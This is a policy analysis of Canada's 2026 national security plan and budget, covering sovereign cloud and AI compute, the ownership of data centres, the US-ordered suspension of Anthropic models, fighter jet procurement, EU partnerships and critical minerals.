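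Encryption can give the department some protection against disclosure. If the department alone holds the keys, an operator under an American order can hand over only scrambled files. But the model has to read a file to summarise it, so the data is normally unscrambled in the machine's memory while the model works. Some newer chips encrypt that memory as well, but the department must then trust the chip's designer, and in both data centres that designer is an American company.

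Moving to a Canadian operator reduces the legal risk most if the operator has no American business. This conflicts with the federal government's aim of helping Canadian technology companies grow and sell abroad, because the nearest large market is the United States. Every office or contract there strengthens an American court's claim to jurisdiction. An operator that serves only Canada would carry less legal risk, but it would probably be smaller and more expensive.

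The two data centres differ most clearly in who can switch the system off, and the Anthropic episode in June 2026 is the best evidence of how that power works. The US government sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic responded on 12 June that it would "abruptly disable" them for every user, including Americans, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) reports that the company also called the order disproportionate.

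In the American-owned data centre, a directive of this kind could reach the department through the model's developer or through the operator. In the Canadian-owned one, the department's exposure depends on where the model runs. If the department has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) on machines in Montreal, nobody abroad can turn it off, though it would stop improving after such a directive. If the department reaches an American model over the internet, the Canadian data centre gives no protection. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, also saw a financial risk, because provinces betting on data centres now had to treat a possible shutdown as an investment risk.

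The chips are the same in both places. Shannon stresses that Nvidia's processors depend on the company's own programming system, CUDA, so changing suppliers would mean rewriting software as well as buying hardware. Without Nvidia's updates, the machines would keep working, but newly discovered security flaws would go unfixed.

The move therefore puts the system under Canadian ownership and, if the model is on site, means that only the department can shut it off. It weakens the American courts' claim without necessarily ending it. The department may get a less capable model, because American developers do not usually let customers install the best ones on their own machines. That looks like a reasonable trade-off for refugee files, where a leak could get someone killed and a good summary does not require the most capable model, but the move would waste money if the department only needed weather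 forecasts.

### What counts as Canadian

Da Mota objects that the Plan gives officials no rule for choices like this one. The government lists cloud, AI compute, quantum and telecommunications as capabilities "but never defines what sovereignty means in practice with these technologies". In his view, Canada is not autonomous if it depends on digital systems it neither owns nor controls. He also wants clearer limits on what counts as "building" a Canadian solution. Without them, an American cloud company could open a subsidiary in Toronto and sell its usual service as a sovereign one.

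The Plan does not define digital sovereignty, but the Treasury Board, which sets administrative rules for departments, does. It defines the term as the capacity to operate effectively and decide independently "regardless of where technologies are developed, hosted, or supported". In *What Canada Can Learn From Europe on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the Canadian Shield Institute contrasts this with the European Union's definition, which calls for autonomous decisions "without undue reliance on external actors", and says it prefers the European ambition.

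Both definitions are vague, but the Canadian one is weaker because a department could run everything on American servers and still meet it, provided the department felt able to make its own decisions. The Treasury Board is more exact about the law. Geist reports that it acknowledges that neither using a Canadian supplier nor storing data in Canada guarantees that the data will be beyond the reach of foreign courts. The Board says the government has full legal control only if it runs the service itself or the provider operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction.

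A second definition came with the industry department's November changes to the AI Compute Access Fund. To count as sovereign, a compute provider must now meet four conditions:

- incorporation in Canada
- "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority"
- computing infrastructure in Canada
- processing and storage of data in Canada

This definition comes fairly close to da Mota's rule against foreign majority owners, and the word "ultimate" is presumably meant to stop a foreign parent from qualifying through a local subsidiary. Geist points out that the department has not defined decision-making authority, and that the conditions do not cover a Canadian-owned provider that is within reach of American courts. The definition also applies to only one subsidy programme, so a department buying cloud services or a bank choosing where to keep its records does not have to follow it.

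Ownership is a hard test to apply, as Cohere, which Ottawa treats as a national champion, shows. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, the government made its October commitment alongside private investors including Nvidia, Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group. Cohere had announced its German merger in April (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). A company can raise most of its capital abroad and still pass da Mota's test if no single foreign parent holds a majority. Whether Canadians would then make the decisions depends on voting rights and board seats, which neither his test nor the word "ultimate" settles.

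The location of Cohere's headquarters may matter less than how it delivers its product. If a department installs Cohere's model on its own machines, the company never holds the files, so it has nothing to disclose to any court. If the department sends the files to Cohere's cloud instead, the company's American business could affect whether a US court can order it to disclose them.

### The case for foreign suppliers

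A strict definition would have drawbacks, and da Mota partly agrees, writing that Canada cannot build everything and should not try. Foreign providers often sell the better product. Codefor.ca, which criticizes Canada's dependence on American companies, concedes that they gave Canadian governments "cheap and secure cloud services". An American cloud company can spend far more than a small Canadian one on stopping intruders. A department that moved its files to a badly defended Canadian data centre to keep them from American courts might make them easier for Russian hackers to steal.

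Strict rules could also exclude the companies Ottawa is counting on. A ban on foreign investors or foreign launches would disqualify Telesat, and a ban on imported chips would disqualify every AI data centre in the country.

Reserving every sensitive contract for Canadian owners would also complicate the turn to Europe. It would be hard to reconcile with the commitment Canada and the EU made at the Montreal summit in October to give each other reciprocal access to their cloud and AI markets, which Geist (2026) describes in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 281*. In *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, Geist (2026) asks readers to imagine Washington setting the conditions behind the European deal. These include limits on a "Buy Canadian" approach to the cloud and a right for the other party to suspend the arrangement if Canada no longer met its standards. Many Canadians would call such terms a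 loss of sovereignty if the United States proposed them.

In remarks that Robertson (2026) posted in November, Carney said it would be simpler to stay within the Western alliance and "take first best technologies". But he said that after Greenland, the talk of a 51st state and Starlink in Ukraine, nobody could responsibly assume this was entirely safe.

No single standard suits every system, but the government could still define the terms and set a standard for each system. It could sort its data by the harm that disclosure or an outage would cause, then state which kinds of control each class needs. Public weather data might need only a second supplier. Refugee claims might need a model hosted on site and a Canadian operator with no American business. Military intelligence might need machines that the government runs itself. Companies would then know what to build, and ministers could still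 buy abroad where the risk was small.

The lack of such a scheme matters most for private companies. Federal departments at least have the Treasury Board's guidance, but companies in the eight critical sectors, such as drug makers, railways and payment companies, have no comparable guidance on how much foreign control is too much.

### Frontier AI among the dangers

In the Plan, the government also treats AI as a threat, listing frontier AI with pandemics and authoritarian aggression among the dangers Canada must withstand. In the same sentence, it lists good intelligence, satellite communications, secure telecommunications and data storage as what the country needs to do so. Grouping the most capable AI models with these other dangers is a strong statement, and the sentence does not explain what the models might do.

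Someone could use an AI model against Canada. Carney warned in June that foreign AI platforms could be used this way, according to ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). A capable model can help an attacker find flaws in a power company's software or write convincing propaganda in both official languages. A foreign government could also withhold a model that Canadians have come to rely on, as happened about a week after Carney's warning.

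The four remedies in the sentence suit these dangers fairly well. Intelligence can reveal who is behind an attack, secure networks are harder to break into, and data storage under Canadian control limits what a foreign government can take or withhold.

Canadian ownership offers little protection against danger from the models themselves, which can give dangerously wrong advice or pursue goals their developers did not intend. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, separates malicious use from malfunctions and includes loss of control among the malfunctions. A model prone to malfunction will have the same faults whether it runs in a data centre in Virginia or Montreal, and a secure satellite link will still carry its output.

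Domestic control would help with part of the problem, because a Canadian operator could shut down a harmful model on Canadian machines without asking anyone abroad. If the model ran in the United States, Canada would have to ask the developer or the American government to act. The June order showed that the American government can take a frontier model out of service within days when it considers national security at stake. Canada still has no general AI law that would allow its government to do the same.

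The Plan lists cloud and AI compute among the things to build, but it doesn't tell departments that take their priorities from it to test what runs on them. The government may have left testing out because it already had a safety institute and an AI strategy. The omission becomes more serious as Ottawa becomes a shareholder in Cohere, because the government will then profit from a developer whose models its own institute may need to criticise.

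## Defence, the United States and other partners in the Plan

The Plan's third national interest is a "cooperative, clear-eyed" relationship with the United States. The government wants it to rest on mutual respect, on each country's sovereignty and on "shared responsibility" for keeping the continent secure. A few lines later, the Plan calls Europe a longstanding, like-minded partner and an ally, words it does not use in its sentences on the United States. Vincent Rigby had predicted that any strategy would admit to difficulties with Washington but still describe the United States as a committed ally. The passage does neither openly, though "clear-eyed" hints at the difficulties and "cooperative" is its warmest description of the relationship.

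Lagassé takes the phrase to mean that defending the continent with the United States remains a priority, but that Canada will contribute on its own terms and not as a subordinate. He thinks Ottawa knows that Washington does not always have Canada's interests at heart and may act aggressively again. He compares Canada to a tenant whose muscular roommate gets angry and steals food when drunk. The tenant can't move out, so he puts a lock on his bedroom door and buys a mini-fridge.

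It is easy to name policies that would give Canada its own backups, such as a second satellite network or a Canadian source of artillery propellant. It is harder to say how Canada could guard against the United States, because the two countries run their air defences together.

### NORAD, NATO and the Arctic

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is a joint military command that watches the skies over Canada and the United States and sends fighters to meet intruders. Its commander is American and its deputy commander is Canadian. A Canadian general was running its operations centre on the morning of 11 September 2001. To leave NORAD, Canada would have to build far more radars, command posts and fighters of its own. Even then, a bomber or missile heading over the Arctic for Chicago would cross Canadian airspace, so the United States would want a say in how Canada defended that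 airspace.

The government accepts this dependence. It promises to meet its NORAD and NATO targets and to honour its commitments as "a responsible ally". But it can change where it buys the equipment it contributes. In March 2025 Carney announced a $6 billion over-the-horizon radar, which bounces signals off the upper atmosphere to detect aircraft and missiles far beyond the range of ordinary radar. Canada is buying the technology from Australia and will share the warnings with the United States through NORAD. This is probably the best example of what Lagassé describes, since it gives Washington a better-defended continent while letting Canada use a supplier other than the United States.

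Cooperation is more awkward in the Arctic, where the United States is Canada's main defence partner but also disputes part of Canada's authority. The Privy Council Office promises "a robust, permanent presence in our Arctic" and close security cooperation with "like-minded Arctic countries". A few years ago, that phrase would clearly have meant the seven Arctic states in NATO, which are all of them except Russia. The phrase less clearly includes the United States now that Trump has pressed Denmark to give up Greenland. The United States has also long treated the Northwest Passage as an international strait, while Canada considers it internal waters. Bases and patrols let Canada both watch for Russian activity and show that it governs the region.

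The government adds that its Arctic presence and NORAD will "anchor our wider role in the hemisphere". The Trump administration's December 2025 security strategy sought to restore American pre-eminence there. According to McGill's *Vincent Rigby on What Trump's National Security Strategy Means for Canada* (2025), Rigby drew attention on a panel that month to what its focus on the hemisphere could mean for Canada. He also found the strategy surprisingly lenient towards Russia and saw possible threats to NATO. Rigby and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discuss continental defence and possible American reactions in *What's in Canada's New National Security Plan?* (Rigby, 2026).

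His point about Russia matters for "shared responsibility" because NORAD exists largely to watch for Russian bombers and missiles. If Washington came to see Russia as less of a threat, Canada and the United States could keep the same radars and command posts and still disagree about what they were for. Canada, which has troops in Latvia, would also find it harder to treat its NORAD and NATO commitments as parts of one policy.

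### What the armed forces are for

The Plan gives the Canadian Armed Forces the "clear, central mission" of defending Canada and Canadian interests. Lagassé considers the wording deliberately loose. Because it gives Canada's interests the same weight as its territory, governments can keep sending troops abroad much as they have since 1945. One of his readers took the same words to mean the end of peacekeeping. Lagassé's reading is probably more accurate, since the day after the launch European leaders welcomed Canada's interest in playing a larger part in the EU's security missions, which have included a peacekeeping force in Bosnia.

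The government also wants the forces to lead in "defence in depth", which means stopping an attacker in successive layers, starting far from home. By that logic, a brigade in Latvia helps defend Canada. Lagassé finds a rough order of priorities in the text. The forces should be able to contribute to security in the Indo-Pacific and the Middle East, which he reads as a weaker commitment than the one to Europe. But the mission is broad enough to justify nearly any deployment, so it will not help a minister choose between two requests for the only available battalion.

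The government wants Canadian companies to be able to equip and sustain the forces, and wants procurement to focus on "maximizing strategic autonomy and resilience". Taken literally, "maximizing" would put autonomy ahead of price, delivery date and performance. Lagassé interprets strategic autonomy in this field more modestly, as carrying out the Defence Industrial Strategy. That strategy left the trade-offs to the Defence Investment Agency, so the stronger wording has not yet changed how anyone makes them.

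The commitment to stronger defence intelligence may do more for Canada's autonomy than its place in the text suggests. Canada gets much of its intelligence from the United States and the other Five Eyes countries, and a government that relies on an ally's information tends to reach the ally's conclusions. In 2003, however, Canada stayed out of the invasion of Iraq, and its own analysts had doubted the American claims about Iraqi weapons. Collecting more of its own intelligence would make such judgements easier for Canada and give it more to trade with its partners. It would not replace American spy satellites, which Canada could not afford to duplicate.

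### The F-35

Autonomy and partnership with Washington conflict most visibly over Canada's purchase of fighter jets. In January 2023, Canada agreed to buy 88 F-35As from the American company Lockheed Martin (Buckby, 2026, *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets*). Carney put the order under review soon after he took office. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026), the government was due to finish the review in the fall of 2025 but was still deliberating a year later, when the air force received its first two jets at a base in Arizona.

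On 29 October, the day Carney launched the Plan, Defence Minister David McGuinty told reporters that the F-35 order remained under review and that the government would take all the time it needed. paNOW's *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026) reports that he said the government was weighing industrial benefits and the new autonomous aircraft that can fly alongside fighters. Ottawa has committed money to at least the first 16 jets and ordered spare parts, which leaves up to 72 jets undecided.

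The main argument for buying all 88 F-35s is partnership. American pilots fly the jet in NORAD, and many European allies fly it too, so Canada could share training, tactics and data with them. The jet is also hard to detect on radar. Canadian companies make parts for the worldwide fleet, which gives them work on far more aircraft than Canada would own.

The case against the F-35 is that the United States would have too much control over it. The jet needs regular software updates, files that help it recognise enemy radars, and spare parts from a shared pool, all supplied through a system that the United States runs. American officials have denied that the jet contains a "kill switch". The denial is credible but only partly reassuring, because a fleet without parts and updates would become less useful within months. Trump added to the worry in 2025 when he mused about selling allies jets with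 reduced capabilities. The F-35 order predates the control condition in Build-Partner-Buy, and it is hard to see how the jet could meet that condition.

Sweden's Saab offers the Gripen E as an alternative to the F-35. Pugliese (2026) reports in *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab* that Saab would build the aircraft in Canada with several of the country's leading aerospace firms. Buckby adds that Saab has raised the possibility of engine overhauls in Mississauga, Ontario. Canada would gain a production line and more freedom to maintain and modify its aircraft. But the engine comes from the American company General Electric, and Washington can block its export. The Gripen would therefore reduce Canada's dependence on the United States without ending it, and would add a smaller dependence on Sweden. The Gripen is also easier to detect on radar than the F-35.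 A new factory would take years to deliver aircraft, and Canada's current fighters date from the 1980s.

Ottawa could also buy both F-35s and Gripens. A mixed fleet might exceed 88 aircraft, according to industry sources cited in Charron's *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens* (2026). Canada would still have fighters if one supplier failed it, though an American refusal to supply engine parts could affect the Gripens too. Canada would also have to pay for two sets of simulators, mechanics and spare parts. The estimated cost of the F-35s alone had risen 46 per cent to $27.7 billion by 2024, not counting at least $5.5 billion in other requirements, according to EconoTimes' *Canada’s First F-35s Reach U.S. Base* (2026).

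A mixed fleet is insurance against Washington withholding support, and whether it is worth the price depends on how likely Canada thinks that is. The government could have used the Plan to explain in general terms how it judges that risk. Delay favours the American jet, because once Canada has trained pilots, built hangars and stocked parts for 16 F-35s, each additional one costs less to bring into service than the first Gripen.

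The United States has a commercial interest in the outcome. Pete Hoekstra, the US ambassador, recently called the F-35 "the best fighter in the world", and the US Trade Representative had already listed Canada's Sovereign Cloud Initiative as a trade concern. American officials are therefore likely to care more about individual purchases than about the Plan's general language. The Plan is a 13-page statement of priorities that takes no contract away from an American company, but cutting 72 jets from the F-35 order would, at a time when the two countries are at odds over trade.

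### Coalitions that change with the issue

The government's main alternative to relying on Washington is variable geometry coalitions, in which Canada works with different groups of countries on different issues. Carney had already used the term at Davos. It comes from debates about European integration, where some countries wanted to integrate more closely than others. Canada might support Ukraine with one group, finance mines with a second and develop AI with a third. The United States could belong to some of these groups without having a veto over the rest.

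Working through different coalitions for different interests reduces Canada's dependence because no single partner is essential to everything, but it also gives Canada less assured support. NATO members have promised by treaty to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and they have a standing headquarters to plan for it. A coalition around a shared interest may have neither, and it can dissolve when the interest changes. Canada also has to supply diplomats and money to every group it joins.

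The Plan does not settle which countries are eligible to be partners. The government says it will work pragmatically with countries "who share our interests" and looks for new partners in the Middle East and Africa. The Prime Minister's Office release describes new partnerships with allies "anchored in our common values". Shared interests and common values are different tests. The United Arab Emirates, which pledged in November 2025 to invest $70 billion in Canada, shares an interest in Canadian energy and AI but is not a democracy. Its money would make Canada less reliant on American investors, but it would also give an authoritarian government a stake in some of the sectors that the Plan is meant to protect.

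### The Montreal summit

Europe is by far the largest of these bets. Carney's summit with EU leaders in Montreal ended the day after the launch. In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) announced an Alliance for the Future to create "a common prosperity and economic security space". They also want Canada to become the EU's first associate member, with as close a partnership as possible without joining. They have yet to decide what this would involve.

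The summit produced more than twenty measures, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026), and opened negotiations on others. These are the ones that bear most on technology and defence:

| Measure | Status on 30 October 2026 | Likely effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| European supercomputing partnership | Canada has joined | Less need to rent American computing for research |
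| Digital trade agreement | Negotiations concluded | More customers in Europe, but no new suppliers |
| Link between instant payment systems | To be negotiated | Possible alternative to American card networks for transatlantic payments |
| Next Horizon Europe research programme | To be negotiated | More research partners outside the United States |
| Security and Defence Partnership | Already in force, to be put into practice faster | More possible suppliers of military equipment |
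| Associate membership | Terms to be decided | Unknown |

The supercomputing partnership gives Canadian researchers and businesses access to JUPITER in Germany, one of the world's most powerful computers. Canadians who use it will depend less on American cloud companies but just as much on American chips, since JUPITER runs on roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips. They will also share the machine with researchers from across Europe. The access is useful while Canada waits for its own public supercomputer, due in 2031, but it is a poor substitute because Canada will not control who gets time on JUPITER.

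The leaders also promised joint work on the technologies behind AI, including "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure". American companies dominate Europe's cloud market too, so Europe is not an obvious replacement supplier. A Canadian or European cloud company would have a better chance of growing large enough to compete if it could sell to governments on both sides of the Atlantic. By da Mota's standard, though, a European-owned cloud would still leave Canada relying on a system it does not control.

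Moving a dependence from the United States to the EU can nevertheless make Canada safer. An American president can impose a tariff or an export restriction in a day, as the Anthropic order showed. The EU usually needs many governments to agree before it acts, and few of them have much to gain from coercing Canada. But the same process makes Europe slow to help in an emergency. European partners can also set demanding conditions, such as the right to suspend the cloud arrangement that Geist criticised.

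The two sides agreed to strengthen defence cooperation on industry, space, maritime security and hybrid threats. They will build on Canada's participation in Permanent Structured Cooperation, a framework in which groups of EU countries develop military capabilities together. Since 2021, Canada has belonged to one of its projects, on moving troops and equipment quickly across Europe. These commitments mostly extend existing work and came without figures. According to *At pivotal summit, Canadian-European security cooperation is a central focus* (Höller, 2026), the proposed measures were meant to give Canada and Europe more responsibility for their own security while reinforcing NATO. Reinforcing NATO is sensible, since European countries themselves rely on the United States for much of their satellite intelligence, air transport and nuclear deterrence.

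The leaders only "take note" of the Defence, Security and Resilience Bank, a multinational lender for military spending that Canada is pursuing with some EU members. In diplomatic language, taking note of something signals less support than welcoming it. The bank is an example of variable geometry, because Canada can go ahead with the willing countries without waiting for the rest of the EU.

Canada was also franker about the United States in its Montreal joint statement with the EU than in the Plan. In the statement, the two "deeply regret" the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court and place the United Nations at the centre of the international order. This partly answers Axworthy's criticism that the Plan lacked such commitments. It is safer for Canada to criticise the United States alongside the EU's 27 members than on its own.

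### Critical minerals

With critical minerals, Canada is usually the supplier. It mines nickel, cobalt and uranium and has large deposits of lithium, graphite and rare earths, which are used in magnets for fighter jets, electric cars and wind turbines. Its weak point is processing. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and nearly all the graphite for batteries, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths. A Canadian factory can therefore depend on China for a material even when Canada has its own deposits.

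Private companies have struggled to fix this because Chinese producers can lower prices until a new competitor fails. During its G7 presidency in 2025, Canada launched an alliance with other countries to share the risk. That October it announced 26 investments and partnerships worth $6.4 billion. One of the main tools is the offtake agreement, in which a government or manufacturer promises to buy part of a mine's output. The mining company can then show a bank that it will have revenue and borrow the money to build. Ottawa agreed to buy graphite from Nouveau Monde Graphite in Quebec and scandium, a metal that strengthens aluminium, from Rio Tinto.

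These partnerships reduce dependence when they fund refineries in Canada as well as mines. If the ore goes to Japan, Germany or the United States for processing, Canada replaces a Chinese supplier with a friendlier one. That is an improvement, but Canada still depends on another country for the finished metal.

The United States is one of the keenest buyers of Canadian minerals. American law treats Canada as a domestic source for some defence funding, and since 2024 the Pentagon has put money into Canadian graphite and cobalt projects. "Cooperative" and "clear-eyed" fit together best here, because Canada can provide the alternative to China that Washington needs. Canada would keep more of its bargaining power if its contracts with American buyers left some output for other customers.

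## Money, policies and law after the Plan

At a briefing on 29 October, officials gave reporters dates for most of the Plan's promises. The Canadian Press reported that the new foreign policy would come first, in about a month, and that the policies on defence, public safety, economic security and intelligence would follow "over coming months". By 7 December the government had published none of the five, but it had set a date for the foreign policy.

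| Promise | Timing | Position on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | About a month after the launch | Release set for 9 December |
| Policies on economic security, defence, public safety and intelligence | "Over coming months" | Not published |
| Proposals to modernise national security law | Within a year | Due by late October 2027 |
| First ministers' meeting on national security | Likely 2027 | Still to come |
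| Updated strategy | At least every four years | Due by October 2030 |

A delay of about ten days on the foreign policy is trivial after a 21-year wait. The other four policies have no deadline. Lagassé compared the Plan's slow progress towards publication to Zeno's paradox, in which a runner who must always cover half the remaining distance never arrives. He expects the five policies only "soon-ish".

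The order of publication matters more than the delay. The Plan puts economic security first, and the economic security policy would have to settle which technologies Canada makes itself. With the foreign policy published first, diplomats will start looking for partners in quantum computing or semiconductors before they know what Canada wants to keep at home.

### The foreign policy document

Global Affairs Canada's press advisory of 7 December, *Minister Anand to release new Canadian foreign policy document* (2026), gives only the arrangements for the release. Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand is to present the country's "first global foreign policy document in over two decades" in a speech in the Ottawa area at 8 a.m. on 9 December. Paul Martin's government published the last one in 2005. The Trudeau government set out its priorities in a 2017 speech by Chrystia Freeland, then foreign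 minister, but never wrote a full strategy.

The Plan already settles much of what Anand's document has to cover. Kapelos (2026), in *Canada to unveil new foreign policy next week*, lists the instructions:

- establish a new relationship with the United States
- diversify trade while protecting national and economic security
- turn diplomacy towards Canadian commercial interests
- build new coalitions, particularly among middle powers
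- bring the separate Indo-Pacific, African and Arctic strategies into one global framework
- redirect development aid towards Canadian interests and values

Sources told Kapelos that the document would be more comprehensive than the Plan, which critics had faulted for its lack of detail.

Combining the regional strategies will be difficult because they come from a different period. The Trudeau government's 2022 Indo-Pacific Strategy called China "an increasingly disruptive global power". Carney has since sought closer ties with China, India, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and Kapelos reports a much more mixed reaction to this at home than his Davos speech received abroad. Ottawa has also decided to bar Chinese telecommunications equipment from Canada's newest networks. A foreign policy that puts trade first would need to specify which technologies companies may buy from China or develop with Chinese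 partners, or each department will decide for itself.

Anand put the Plan's term "strategic autonomy" at the front of her address to the UN General Assembly in September, according to CP24's *Anand tells UN that Canada seeks ‘strategic autonomy,’ relies on civil debate* (2026). The Plan doesn't define the term, and her document will be the government's first chance since the launch to do so.

### Budget 2026

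The government presented its budget on 5 November, a week after the Plan. Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026) is titled "Masters of our destiny". In the department's *Cover letter by Prime Minister and Finance Minister* (2026), Carney and his finance minister promise to make Canadians *maîtres chez nous*, masters in their own house, and to diversify Canada's trade and technologies "so no one can dictate our choices". Quebec's Liberals won the 1962 provincial election with the slogan *maîtres chez nous* and a promise to nationalise private electricity companies.

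The budget has sections on critical minerals, electricity, airports, food supply and the digital transformation of finance, all of which correspond to Strategic Capabilities in the Plan. But these sections are in separate chapters on investment and the cost of living, which do not follow the Plan's list of eight capabilities. Anyone calculating how much the government is spending on food security as a matter of national security, for example, has to decide which measures to count.

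Electricity is by far the largest of these items. The government proposed another $52 billion for electrification as part of its plan to double the country's generating capacity by 2050 (Reevely, 2026, *The Liberals pledge $52B more to double Canada’s electricity capacity by 2050*). Extended tax credits account for $38.5 billion of that. The credits cost the government money only when companies build something, so the final cost depends on how much investment they attract.

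### The 500-megawatt pledge

The main measure for emerging technologies is a promise to "enable Canadian AI companies to access 500 [megawatts] of sovereign AI compute" with the help of "new financial tools, such as backstops and offtake agreements". That sentence contains no dollar amount, owner or completion date. Four days after the budget, the government still appeared to be designing the measure, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026).

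The pledge addresses a credit problem. A company that wants to build a data centre must borrow heavily, and its lenders want customers who have committed to renting the machines for years. Because a Canadian startup with two years of cash in the bank cannot make that commitment convincingly, the developer sells its future capacity to a large foreign technology company that can. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the Prime Minister who helped design the $2 billion compute strategy of 2024, described this in Scott's article as a "chicken-and-egg, Catch-22 problem".

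There is a capacity shortage. Ali Asaria of the software company Transformer Lab said that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". The chief executive of Telus said in May, in a Government of Canada release (2026), that the company's Rimouski data centre had sold out.

The two tools would work differently:

- **A backstop** is a guarantee. Suppose ten startups together reserve a 50-megawatt data centre for five years. If two of them fail, the government pays their share of the rent until the operator finds new tenants. If none fails, the guarantee costs nothing.
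- **An offtake agreement** is an advance purchase, like the ones Ottawa has signed for graphite and scandium. The government would commit to buying the computing power itself and pass it on to Canadian firms. It would have to pay whether or not they wanted it.

Scott expects Ottawa to assemble groups of smaller companies and guarantee their agreed purchases, an arrangement closer to a backstop. This is probably the better choice while computing power is scarce, because an operator who loses a tenant can find another within weeks. But if demand for AI fell, many startups would go bankrupt at once and nobody would take over their contracts. The government's payments would then peak when computing power was least valuable.

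Private companies would own the data centres under either arrangement, because the stated purpose is to mobilise private capital. Whether those companies must be Canadian depends on what "sovereign" means in the budget. Three weeks later the industry department required ultimate Canadian ownership for the top subsidy under its AI Compute Access Fund. If the same test applies here, Bell and Telus could supply the 500 megawatts, but CoreWeave, the American company chosen to run Cohere's data centre, could not.

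It is also unclear how much of the capacity would be new. From 15 January to 15 February that year, the government had invited companies to propose large sovereign data centres, and prospective partners offered 850 megawatts by 2030. The budget promises access to 500 megawatts. Ottawa could meet that promise by reserving part of those projects for startups, which would help the startups but would not increase the country's total computing capacity.

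### How much computing 500 megawatts buys

A figure in megawatts says little to most readers about how much computing a data centre can do. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that went on sale in 2024 and 2025, draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip with its share of the other electronics. Cooling and power losses bring this to roughly 2 kilowatts. On that assumption:

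500,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 250,000 chips

Newer chips do more work but also draw more power. At 3 kilowatts each, the same data centres would hold about 167,000 of them.

This is a lot by Canadian standards. Boston Consulting Group, which Scott cites, puts the country's existing AI data centre capacity at 300 megawatts, or 150,000 chips on the first assumption. But Bell alone plans 1.2 gigawatts in Saskatchewan, more than twice the federal pledge. Mullin called the target reasonable, though he thought 500 megawatts might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

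Bell has announced a $50 billion buildout for its Saskatchewan data centre. At the same cost per megawatt, Canada's 500-megawatt target would cost roughly $21 billion, nearly all of it private money. That is less than four weeks of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, which is about US$220 billion, or roughly $300 billion in Canadian dollars.

Ottawa's own exposure would be smaller but could still be large. Assuming a chip rents for $3.50 an hour, renting 250,000 of them would cost about $7.7 billion a year. If the government guaranteed all of that rent and a fifth of the tenants defaulted and were not replaced, it would owe about $1.5 billion a year, compared with $2.3 billion in total for the June AI strategy. Parliament should therefore know the upper limit of any guarantee before the government signs it, even if the expected cost is low.

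The Compute Access Fund, which the government enlarged to $1 billion on 26 November, will fill only a small part of this capacity. It covers projects costing between $100,000 and $5 million and runs until 31 March 2030, according to Faisal. At the same assumed price, a $5 million project could rent about 160 chips for a year. If the government spent the entire fund at the 80 per cent rate, it would support $1.25 billion of computing, enough to rent about 12,000 chips until the fund closes, or 5 per cent of the 250,000. The subsidy suits companies adapting an existing model or running a product, but a company training its own large model needs something closer to the budget pledge.

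### Digital government and AI governance

The budget's biggest new spending on digital systems is for the government's own computers. Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, identifies $1 billion for a Government Transformation Fund to speed up information technology projects and $21.8 million for fellowships to recruit experts. Both come under Digital Transformation Canada, a new federal body whose aims include strengthening digital sovereignty.

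Osborne, of the Canadian Shield Institute, thinks the fund could do that if it pays for systems that the government builds itself with Canadian suppliers. She points to France, which built its own secure messaging platform for public servants. But the Canadian government has not said which projects it will fund. A department could instead spend its share on moving old records to an American cloud, which would also count as digital transformation.

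More broadly, she argues that Carney's budgets concentrate on physical infrastructure and neglect the digital systems on which the economy runs, a criticism she also made of the 2025 budget. The new money for electrification is 52 times the size of the transformation fund, which is consistent with her argument. The comparison is a little unfair, because power lines cost far more than software and data centres need electricity. But doubling a country's electricity supply does not necessarily reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies, which may turn out to be the main customers for the extra power.

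The budget also includes funding for digital regulation and AI governance, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). If Parliament passes the online safety and privacy bills that the government introduced over the summer, regulators will need this money to investigate complaints and check what companies do with personal data. The money cannot make up for the lack of a general AI law, because hiring more staff does not give an agency more legal powers.

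The security chapter, *A safe and sovereign Canada* (Department of Finance Canada, 2026), lists the "safe and responsible use" of AI alongside online safety, financial crime and emergency preparedness. This goes slightly further than the Plan, which mentions frontier AI only as a danger.

### Defence and security spending

The defence part of the same chapter begins with money the government had already announced: $81.8 billion in the 2025 budget and another $2.4 billion in the spring of 2026. The $2.4 billion was for military aid to Ukraine and for setting up the Defence Investment Agency as a separate body. The government had proposed $103.8 million over five years to run the agency, so nearly all of the $2.4 billion presumably went to Ukraine.

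Canada reached NATO's old defence spending target of 2 per cent of GDP in the 2025–26 fiscal year, for the first time since the end of the Cold War. The government says it has a funded plan to reach 4 per cent within the decade. Canada's GDP is a little over $3 trillion, so each extra percentage point means more than $30 billion a year. Some of this may go to infrastructure instead of weapons, because NATO's new target counts both. A port or a secure telecommunications network could count towards both the NATO target and the Plan's Strategic Capabilities.

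Several purchases have moved ahead. In June, Canada signed formal agreements with Australia and BAE Systems Australia for the over-the-horizon radar, which the government expects to add nearly $290 million a year to GDP. The chapter also lists new submarines, the GlobalEye aircraft and Canadian-made armoured vehicles. On domestic security, the government mentions hiring 2,000 more federal police and border officers and proposes new measures for disaster preparedness in First Nations communities. Military recruitment, long a weakness, is at its highest level in three decades.

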